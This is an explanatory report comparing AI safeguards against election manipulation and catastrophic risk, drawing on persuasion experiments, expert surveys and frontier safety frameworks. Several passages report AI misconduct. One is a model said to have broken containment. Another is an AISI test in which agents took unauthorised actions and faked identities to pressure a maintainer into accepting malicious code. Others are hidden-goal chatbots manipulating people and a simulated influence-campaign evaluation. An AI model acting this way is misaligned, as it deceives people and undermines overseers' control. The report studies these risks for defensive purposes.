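# Which AI safeguards protect elections and also reduce catastrophic risk

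## What are the two risks, and when does one safeguard serve both?

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) to manipulate elections, for example by imitating a candidate's voice or running thousands of fake accounts. The catastrophic risk is that more capable systems could help someone kill very large numbers of people, or act in ways that nobody can stop. Governments, companies and campaign groups often propose the same safeguards against both. These include tests of what a model can do, marks that identify AI-made content, filters on what a model will answer, incident reporting, limits on computing power, outside audits and stronger public institutions.

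Most of these safeguards act on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which handle many kinds of task. A safeguard built for one danger sometimes also protects against the other, depending on how each kind of harm comes about.

### Election manipulation

Election manipulation here means covert or deceptive efforts to change how people vote, whether they vote, or whether they trust the result. Open campaigning does not count, even if it is very one-sided or a candidate's staff use AI to write the speeches. Manipulation takes four main forms.

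Covert persuasion is an attempt to change political preferences while hiding who is behind the message. Even true arguments count if the sender is hidden. An organised effort of this kind is an influence operation, which Goldstein and colleagues (2023), quoted by the AI safety education organisation BlueDot, define as "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience". The philosopher Bales (2025) reviewed the research up to February 2025 in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He concluded that language models wrote disinformation about as persuasively as people did, and that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little impact on election outcomes up to then.

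Deception about facts or identity misleads voters about events or about who is speaking. Before the 2024 US presidential election, ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, reported that Russian actors had made a video of a fake interview about election fraud in Arizona. A video like that can damage trust in the result without changing anyone's choice of candidate.

Voter suppression keeps people from voting. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-generated phone calls imitating Joe Biden's voice that reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024, days before the state's primary. The calls urged people to "save their vote" for November and showed the faked number of a local political official, so they combined voter suppression with deception about who was calling.

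Attacks on election systems target voter rolls, counting equipment or the computers of election offices. *2024 Election Threat Landscape* (2024), a briefing on threats to US election offices, lists ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. It also describes attackers who used stolen election correspondence to make their lures more convincing. But US intelligence assessments have consistently found no altered or deleted votes in this century's federal elections, according to Protect Democracy's *Foreign interference in American elections, explained* (2026).

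US officials and researchers call foreign efforts to sway people "influence" and foreign attacks on technical systems "interference". The Brennan Center's *Foreign Influence vs. Foreign Interference in Elections* (2026) calls them "distinct problems that require distinct solutions". Even within election manipulation, one safeguard rarely covers every threat. Backups and patched software, for example, help an election office survive ransomware but do nothing about a fake video.

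### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large and often irreversible harm, such as mass deaths, the collapse of critical systems or loss of human control over AI. Writers, laws and company policies set different thresholds for it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the examples of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Bales considers only harm that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

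In catastrophic misuse, someone deliberately uses AI to cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or shutting down power grids. In Chin's account of the weapons case, a model has the relevant capability, a malicious person uses it to make and release a dangerous agent, and mass injury and death follow.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. It can happen without anyone acting maliciously. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model broke containment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, an AI platform. That incident was far from a catastrophe, but a catastrophic loss of control would also begin with a system acting outside the limits people set for it.

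Extreme concentration of power means that a company, a government or a small group uses AI to gain so much control that nobody else can check it. This is the kind of catastrophe most closely related to elections, because voting is one of the ordinary ways to remove people from power. If a government could manipulate every future vote, voters could no longer remove it.

### How experts rank the risks

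Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 214 of the experts completed all three rounds. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. They did so once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations.

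The average expert put the chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for centralisation of power. These estimates fell to 12%, 12% and 11% with pragmatic mitigations. False information, at 12.8% under business as usual, was also among the five risks with the highest expected severity. But that category covers AI systems that mislead people inadvertently, so it is poor evidence about manipulation.

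The category closest to election manipulation, "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", was not among the five most severe risks, but it ranked third when all 272 experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Of these experts, 22.1% chose it, compared with 26.8% for weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% for centralisation of power. This suggests that experts on AI risk consider political manipulation an important concern.

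The severity scale helps explain why the two rankings differ. It described what each level of harm would look like in ten areas, two of which matter most here.

| Level | Physical harm | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|
| 2, minor | Injuries, no deaths | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Systematic voter suppression, undermined institutions |
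| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | Democratic institutions break down, authoritarian takeover |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

An expert who expected AI to disrupt many elections, and nothing worse, would have had to rate the harm as minor. The scale therefore reflects a judgement about how harm to elections compares with loss of life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that its anchors may not match across areas. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

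Another limit is that the experts are specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting. Earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People already worried about AI may have been readier to take part, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The probabilities also cannot be added up because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out. The biggest gap for choosing safeguards is that the team did not ask which mitigations work. Each expert imagined their own package, so the drop from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks measures general optimism about precautions and is little evidence about any one of them.

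### Where the causal paths meet

Some of the same actors contribute to both risks. A state that runs influence operations, for example, may also run cyberattacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists influence and manipulation under malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks, but lists loss of control under malfunctions. Chin's suggested measures against intentional harm include checking who customers are, disrupting malicious use and securing the model against theft, all of which could hinder a propagandist as well as a weapon-builder. They offer much less protection against a system that malfunctions while an honest user is using it, or inside the company that made it.

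The two risks also involve some of the same model capabilities. Saeri and colleagues list persuasion, deception and political strategy as dangerous capabilities, along with weapons development and cyber-offence. An AI system that can talk voters into a false belief might use the same skill on the staff who supervise it. Still, a capability is only a potential source of harm. Chin notes that biological knowledge that could help an attacker also serves medical research. The ability to write persuasive text likewise has both harmful and beneficial uses.

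AI companies can also limit misuse by controlling access to their models. A single model can generate disinformation, enable cyberattacks and speed up weapons development, so Saeri and colleagues argue that a safeguard on the model can in principle reduce many risks at once. Their panel gave the developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. But once a company publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, it no longer controls access and can't see or block what users do.

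Election manipulation may also indirectly make a catastrophe more likely. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that a society loses the capacity to respond to more advanced AI risks when its public consensus and regulators have been weakened. Bales argues more broadly that disinformation, cyberattacks, new weapons and concentrated power could worsen one another until the combined harm becomes catastrophic. Both give reasons to take the possibility seriously, but neither measures how strong the effect is, so this link alone isn't enough to support a claim that protecting elections reduces catastrophic risk.

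### Where they part

The two risks differ most obviously in scale. A stolen election can do enormous damage to a country, but a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen could kill millions of people in many countries. Election harm is also usually easier to reverse. Courts can correct some results and voters can remove a government at the next election, while nobody can reverse mass deaths. However, a manipulated election becomes a catastrophic risk too if it brings to power someone who then abolishes real elections.

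The law also treats the underlying acts differently. According to The Fulcrum, a US news outlet, foreign influence may be legal, as with lobbying or state media, while interference with election systems is generally a crime. The First Amendment bars the US government from limiting Americans' speech or their access to information, even when the source is foreign. Officials can expose a hidden source and prosecute foreign actors who break other laws. A safeguard against covert persuasion therefore has to distinguish deception from a large volume of lawful political speech. Nobody has a comparable right to build a biological weapon, although the filters meant to prevent it also block legitimate biologists.

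The two risks also differ in how many attempts a safeguard must stop, which is less obvious and may matter more for its design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter blocks 99 of every 100 attempts. An influence operation that requests 10,000 fake posts gets only 100. But if 100 people independently seek decisive help with a weapon, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That person would still need materials and laboratory skill, but a filter that ruins a propaganda campaign can leave a serious gap in protection against weapons.

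Election safeguards also face a difficulty. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stress that many outputs can harm institutions together even when each one is acceptable. They contrast one toxic answer, which a developer can fix in the model, with a million polite, rule-abiding submissions that overwhelm a public agency. A filter that checks requests one by one may flag none of them. Some election attacks do resemble the weapons case, since a single convincing fake on the eve of a close vote, or a single break-in to a voter roll, might be enough to cause serious harm.

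### A test for each safeguard

A safeguard that reduces one risk can reduce the other, leave it unchanged, or raise it. Restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies, for instance, might keep them away from people trying to build weapons but give those companies, or the government that licenses them, more means to sway an election. Within catastrophic risk, the same measure might reduce misuse but make extreme concentration of power more likely, so it helps to name the specific harm as well as the broad risk.

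A safeguard serves both risks only if the work done for one also lowers the other, without a second set of tests, thresholds and staff. Sharing a monitoring system is not enough. A company may use one system to check every request for people seeking weapons and for influence operations, but a biologist has to write the tests for weapons, and someone who knows the politics and language of the country concerned has to write those for elections. The thresholds also differ, because a level of suspicion that justifies refusing a question about pathogens would block a great deal of ordinary political writing. The shared system saves the company money on software, but the company can still do well on one risk while neglecting the other.

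An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters for political support. An elections group gives 90% of its concern to election manipulation and 10% to catastrophic risk, and a catastrophe group does the reverse. Each group scores a measure by multiplying its effect on each risk by the group's weight for that risk, adding the results and subtracting the cost. A positive effect means the risk falls.

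| Measure | Effect on election manipulation | Effect on catastrophic risk | Cost | Net value, elections group | Net value, catastrophe group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts both | 10 | 6 | 3 | +6.6 | +3.4 |
| Cuts one only | 10 | 0 | 3 | +6.0 | −2.0 |
| Cuts one, raises the other | 10 | −6 | 3 | +5.4 | −7.4 |

Both groups support the measure that cuts both risks. A group with any other weights would too, because the benefit is always at least 6 and the cost is 3. The groups split over the measure that raises catastrophic risk, which only people who give elections more than about 56% of their concern would support. They also split over the measure that leaves catastrophic risk unchanged, but the catastrophe group would support that one if its cost were below 1.

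Agreement also depends on cost. If the measure that cuts both risks cost 7 instead of 3, the elections group would still gain 2.6, but the catastrophe group would lose 0.6. The example also assumes that the two groups believe the same estimates. If the catastrophe group thought the measure would cut catastrophic risk by 2 instead of 6, the measure's net value to that group at the original cost would fall from 3.4 to −0.2, and the group would withdraw its support even though its priorities hadn't changed.

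## What do tests of AI persuasion show, and for which risk?

Two groups may disagree about a safeguard because they disagree about how much damage a model could do without it. For manipulation, most of the evidence comes from persuasion evaluations, which test how much a model changes people's views or actions, or how readily it tries to. Since late 2024, researchers have run these evaluations on more than 100,000 people, most of them British or American adults taking paid online surveys. The results are much more directly relevant to elections than to catastrophic risk. Even for elections, they leave open the important question of how much chatbots would persuade people outside a survey, who are free to ignore them.

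### How an experiment measures persuasion

In most of these experiments, participants first rate how much they agree with a political statement. Researchers then randomly assign them to a treatment group, which talks with a model that argues for one side, or a control group, which has a neutral conversation or none. Everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups' averages. Random assignment should make the groups alike in age, party and everything else, so if their final answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the conversation.

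Researchers usually report the effect in percentage points, which can mean two things. Some studies measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, so an effect of ten points means that average agreement ended ten points higher in the treatment group, say at 60 instead of 50. Everyone could have moved a little, or a few people could have moved a lot. Other studies measure the share of people who support a policy, so ten points means ten more supporters in every hundred people. Neither figure measures changed votes. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on the scale still disagrees, and someone who changes their mind about a policy may still vote for the same party.

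### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study of this kind is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

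The team then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the older one | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (companies' own models) | 0.6 |
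| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the person, such as age, party and earlier opinions | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after its main training run. The team estimated that this difference affected persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computation would have. The model that picked replies had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind, and it chose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. With its help, a model small enough to run on a laptop became as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. This is a problem for rules that apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing power. Arguments tailored with personal information, which many people fear AI will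 use to exploit each voter's weaknesses, were only slightly more persuasive than good general arguments in these experiments.

The persuasive models all gave a lot of information. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

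The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the team told one large model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. More likely, models become less accurate as they make more claims. A campaign could therefore mislead voters unintentionally by asking for the most persuasive chatbot available. A fact-checking filter could remove much of the deception but leave most of the persuasion intact, so it would do little against a covert operation that uses true arguments.

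### Newer models and stronger competition

All those models date from May 2025 or earlier. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models, most of them newer, on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. They used only two issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants, and measured how many people supported each. They also compared the models with real campaign advertisements. On immigration, a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. The gap was wider on the minimum wage, where the advertisement raised support by 5.9 points and the chatbots by 13.6. However, that advertisement figure came from an earlier study, because a technical fault had left the video blank.

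This comparison favors the chatbots in one respect. The study measures how each message affects people who give it their attention, but not how many people would do so. A campaign can show a short video to millions of people who are waiting to watch something else, whereas the typical chatbot conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the model.

Chen and colleagues disagree with the 2025 study about the value of facts. They copied its instruction to use information and found no overall benefit. The instruction raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Without it, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by calling their representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with more of these appeals, but not in those with more sources and numbers. The researchers did not assign these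 tactics at random, though, so people who were already changing their minds may have prompted more of the appeals.

A newer experiment supports the original explanation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The two teams measured different things, since a conversation can contain dozens of claims without naming a source. The dispute still matters for safeguards because, if persuasion always depended on dense facts, a company could detect it by looking for them in its users' conversations. The GPT-5 results suggest that this method would miss some of the most persuasive conversations.

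The same experiment compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and 19 professional canvassers. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Among the people being persuaded, the sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner told them was wrong.

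Five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect among the people who answered again had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A manipulator would therefore gain more from conversations in the final week before an election than from conversations months earlier, because most of the earlier effect would fade before polling day.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion about candidates rather than policies. They tested 12 models around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and found that the models could shift voters' preferences, largely by presenting relevant facts and evidence. To see how much facts mattered, they forbade some models from using them. Chen and colleagues object that this ban may make a model worse at conversation overall. They also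 point out that Lin's team compared its models with advertising only indirectly, through earlier studies of different people. Because the persuasion took place in an experiment, the results do not show whether AI changed the outcome of any of these elections.

Opinions are also an unreliable guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked models to get British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. Telling the AI to use facts was among the best strategies for changing minds, but it was the worst of eight for getting people to act. The extra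 signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause.

That finding matters for elections because a campaign can win by getting its own supporters to vote as well as by converting opponents. It gives reason to doubt that a company can judge how well a model would mobilise voters, or keep them at home, by testing only its effect on opinions. The evidence is indirect, because signing a petition takes only a minute and the experiment did not measure turnout or try to discourage anyone from taking part.

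### Trying to manipulate and succeeding at it

Persuasion is a normal part of democratic politics, so a test that only measures whether people change their minds cannot separate good arguments from dishonest ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tries to distinguish them. It defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It measures propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour.

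The study involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. One group read cards that argued for one side. The other two groups talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to oppose a policy or to put money in a risky fund. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one of these groups and not to deceive anyone in the other. Afterwards participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

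The team reported efficacy as an odds ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 people change sides after reading the cards and 40 of 100 do so after talking with the model. The odds of changing sides are 20 to 80, or 0.25, with the cards and 40 to 60, or about 0.67, with the model. Dividing the model's odds by the cards' odds gives an odds ratio of about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards.

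To measure propensity, the team had another language model check the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they had not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's views on policy, and both beat the cards on three of the four measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and attacks on other groups with more.

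A company that counts manipulative replies could therefore misjudge a model in either direction. It might worry about one that tries crude tactics and fails, or approve one that rarely uses any of the eight tactics but still persuades people. Tests that examine only a model's answers are also limited, because they show what the model will attempt but not how it affects an audience. For example, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, while recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused on extreme topics.

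The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing beliefs. The study's design may partly explain the health result, because the health cards took the form of customer reviews and may have been unusually convincing. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and America on nearly every measure. A company with good results on supplements in Britain would therefore be unwise to assume that its model is safe to release before an election in India.

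The study also leaves out much of what election officials worry about. It tests the model as a manipulator but not as a tool for producing deceptive material. The faked Biden calls in New Hampshire, for instance, involved no persuasive conversation. A model could do badly in every experiment described so far and still write the script for such a call.

Anthropic has a test that comes closer to this kind of operation. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the method, describes how the model runs a whole campaign with simulated social media tools while simulated moderators try to stop it. One scenario is a fake grassroots movement to suppress voting. To measure ability, the company tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic reported that this version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range of its "Tier 2"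 threshold for harmful manipulation. It also cautioned that the setting is simulated and that the test appears saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top to be told apart. The score is evidence that the model can organise a campaign, but a test with simulated users cannot measure how many real voters would stay at home.

### Do the effects survive outside the laboratory?

Sceptics accept that chatbots are persuasive in experiments but doubt that the experiments resemble politics. Participants are paid to read what the model writes, while voters can close the window, and most never start a political conversation with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues made the same point about their own 2025 results, calling attention a "critical bottleneck". Participants in that study continued for seven turns, though they needed only two to be paid, so they had some interest in the subject,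 but they had already agreed to take a survey.

The best evidence for the sceptics is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Kalla also worked on the comparison with campaign advertisements, so the two results do not come from opposing groups of researchers. The team built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants kept an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

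Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The main reason hidden persuasion had so little effect was that the subject seldom came up. The hidden persuader mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

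The number of people a manipulator would need to reach depends heavily on which figure applies. In an election with ten million voters that one side is about to win by 50.5% to 49.5%, a manipulator has to switch just over 50,000 of the winner's supporters to reverse the result. If each open conversation switched 21 people in 100, about 240,000 conversations would be enough. If eight weeks of hidden persuasion switched 1 in 100, the manipulator would need to reach about five million people, nearly all of the winner's 5.05 million supporters. Both are low estimates, because Velez and colleagues chose basic income as a subject on which people change their minds easily, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

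Hidden persuasion also made users somewhat more likely to find the altered chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would have made the attempt easier to notice. The researchers add that outsiders could catch such a chatbot by sending it the same questions over time and checking the answers for a political shift.

It therefore matters how often voters raise politics themselves, and the figures are low. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the researchers' platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's data for late September 2026, in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Chatbots have so many conversations that these small shares can still represent many people, but those who discuss politics with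 a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

One of several replies to the sceptics is that timing explains some of the tenfold gap, though not most of it. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while the effect of the hidden messages had been fading for days or weeks. On an index of three questions, the hidden messages had an overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The hidden effect was 0.099 among users whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, though these users may have differed from the rest in other ways. That is still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

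The estimate of 1 point is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. A gain near the top of that range would decide many close elections. The experiment also didn't test the strongest method available. The researchers changed only the chatbot's written instructions and kept them restrained. A determined company could use post-training, which produced some of the largest gains in the 2025 experiments.

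The most important reply is that a chatbot company is only one possible manipulator. An influence operation can contact voters directly instead of waiting for them to bring up politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public. AI accounts can also join arguments people are already having online. It is unknown whether people would stay in these exchanges with strangers for long. None of the participants in the experiment by Velez and colleagues received an unexpected message from a persuasive stranger, so the experiment can't rule out either a large effect or a negligible one.

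On present evidence, chatbots can persuade many people who give them several minutes of attention, but very few when they slip politics into everyday conversations. No one has yet measured the effect of AI persuasion on an actual election result. Velez and colleagues recommend that tests measure both how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use and how well it works when it does. Companies hold most of the relevant data, so outside researchers would need their cooperation.

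### Moving many voters or one gatekeeper

Manipulation could contribute to a catastrophe in two ways. First, someone might sway a large population in order to take and keep power. The election experiments are directly relevant to this risk, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could favour whoever builds and controls the best systems, since these companies can decide which positions their models argue for. Second, a person or an AI system might manipulate one individual in a critical position, such as an official who can authorise an attack, a laboratory worker with access to a dangerous pathogen, or an employee who decides whether an AI system is safe. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention people who audit AI systems as possible targets.

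The average effect is a poor measure of this second danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has no influence on 199 people out of 200 but moves the last one from 0 to 100 on a 100-point scale. The average shift is half a point, which most researchers would call negligible. But an attacker who could approach 300 people from the same population would have about a 78% chance of winning over at least one (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78). Conversely, a model might move everyone by ten points on tax policy and never persuade a laboratory worker to break a safety rule.

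The sceptics' main argument is also weaker here. Lack of interest in political conversations with machines protects voters, but an employee who reviews an AI system's work is paid to read what it writes, and an official who relies on an AI adviser may talk with it for hours every week. These staff do have protections that survey participants lack, such as training, colleagues to consult, and much to lose. Public questioning of a chatbot might expose a political bias that affects millions of users, but it would be unlikely to find a lie told to a single user.

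Tests of this kind of manipulation are scarce. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues that may be the closest one with human participants. Chatbots with hidden goals steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the researchers had not told the chatbots which tactics to use. Making personal choices in a study is very different from breaching a duty at work, but the result suggests that a model with its own goal would not need to be told how to manipulate people.

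The most striking evidence came by accident, from a test of hacking skills. In 2026 AISI gave AI agents, models that can act on a computer by themselves, a cybersecurity challenge with access to the internet. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Agents Accused of Social Engineering* reports that AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and that in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then invented several online identities to press the person in charge to accept it. Liu and Gold reported in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that AISI had never before seen a model deceive a real person so seriously without prompting.

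Techzine reported that a human reviewer rejected the code. The incident is good evidence of what DeepMind calls propensity, because it shows that a model pursuing a goal may try to manipulate a person who stands in its way, at least with some of its safeguards lowered. It is poor evidence of efficacy, because one failed attempt doesn't show how often such attempts would succeed. The reviewer could also inspect the code itself and ignore the model's pleading, an advantage many overseers lack.

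The published tests by AI companies do not measure whether a model can persuade someone to act against their professional duties. Anthropic's influence campaign test concerns large audiences. Its newer test on elections grades the model's answers, and Anthropic found fewer bad responses from Claude Opus 5 than from Opus 4.8. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test manipulation in higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held beliefs. Such tests would be more relevant, but the tactics that change someone's beliefs may not be the ones that get them to neglect a professional duty. DeepMind could not predict results on health from results on finance, which is a reason not to assume that results on beliefs would apply to duties.

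Current persuasion evaluations therefore mainly serve elections. Some of the work also applies to catastrophic risk, including the software for running conversations and the methods for spotting manipulative tactics. The rest would have to be redone with different participants, tasks and thresholds. One existing result may be useful for both risks. AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write briefly and slowly, so an organisation could limit how much and how fast an AI system writes to the staff who approve its actions. Nobody has tested this on real overseers, and even with these limits the AI was still as persuasive as a champion debater.

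Researchers could run a direct test without putting anyone in danger. They could pay people to guard something harmless, such as a password or an approval button, offer them a bonus for keeping to the rules, and count how many give in when a model tries to persuade them to break those rules. They would need a large sample. If one person in 200 would give in, a test with 600 participants would still have about a 5% chance of finding no one who does.

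## Do safety frameworks and laws count election manipulation as a catastrophic risk?

A company's promises and legal duties partly determine whether it tests its models for manipulation. Many leading developers publish a frontier safety framework, which lists the severe risks they will look for in their most advanced ("frontier") models and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI included persuasion in its framework in 2023, removed it in 2025, and addressed manipulation again in 2026 in a separate document written to meet legal duties. The European Union's code of practice requires every company that signs it to assess manipulation. California's law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and damage, which a stolen election may not cause.

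### What a framework commits a company to

For each risk on its list, a company defines the level of capability at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. It tests new models against that level, and any model that reaches it needs extra protection. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), "early warning" tests estimate how close a model is to the critical level, and staff start preparing when it reaches a lower alert threshold. Once a model reaches the critical level, staff must develop safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must agree before outsiders can use the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an independent evaluator of AI models, also found commitments to halt development if a model gains a dangerous capability before the protections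 are ready.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company concluded in September 2026 that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first rating at that level, which meant stronger safeguards. A persuasion test could not have had the same effect, because OpenAI's framework no longer had risk levels for persuasion. A company can still study a risk that its framework leaves out, but the framework does not require it to act on the results.

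### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four risks, each on a four-level scale: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI worried that strong persuasion, which normally takes a lot of human effort, would cost almost nothing with a model.

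| Level | What the model can match or do | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible effect |
| Medium | Typical human writing, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Significant help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convincing almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

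OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place. That rule would be hard to apply today. AI has since out-argued champion debaters and professional canvassers in an experiment, which suggests it is more persuasive than an ordinary conversation. But the influence of someone who changes a whole country also depends on fame, organisation and timing, and researchers can't recruit a comparison group of such people. OpenAI would have to decide whether beating a champion debater counts as "high". If it did, OpenAI couldn't release the model unless safeguards brought the score down.

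It never had to make that decision, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion in April of that year. The new version tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk now had to meet five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework:

- plausible, with an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable, through tests that closely follow the potential for that harm;
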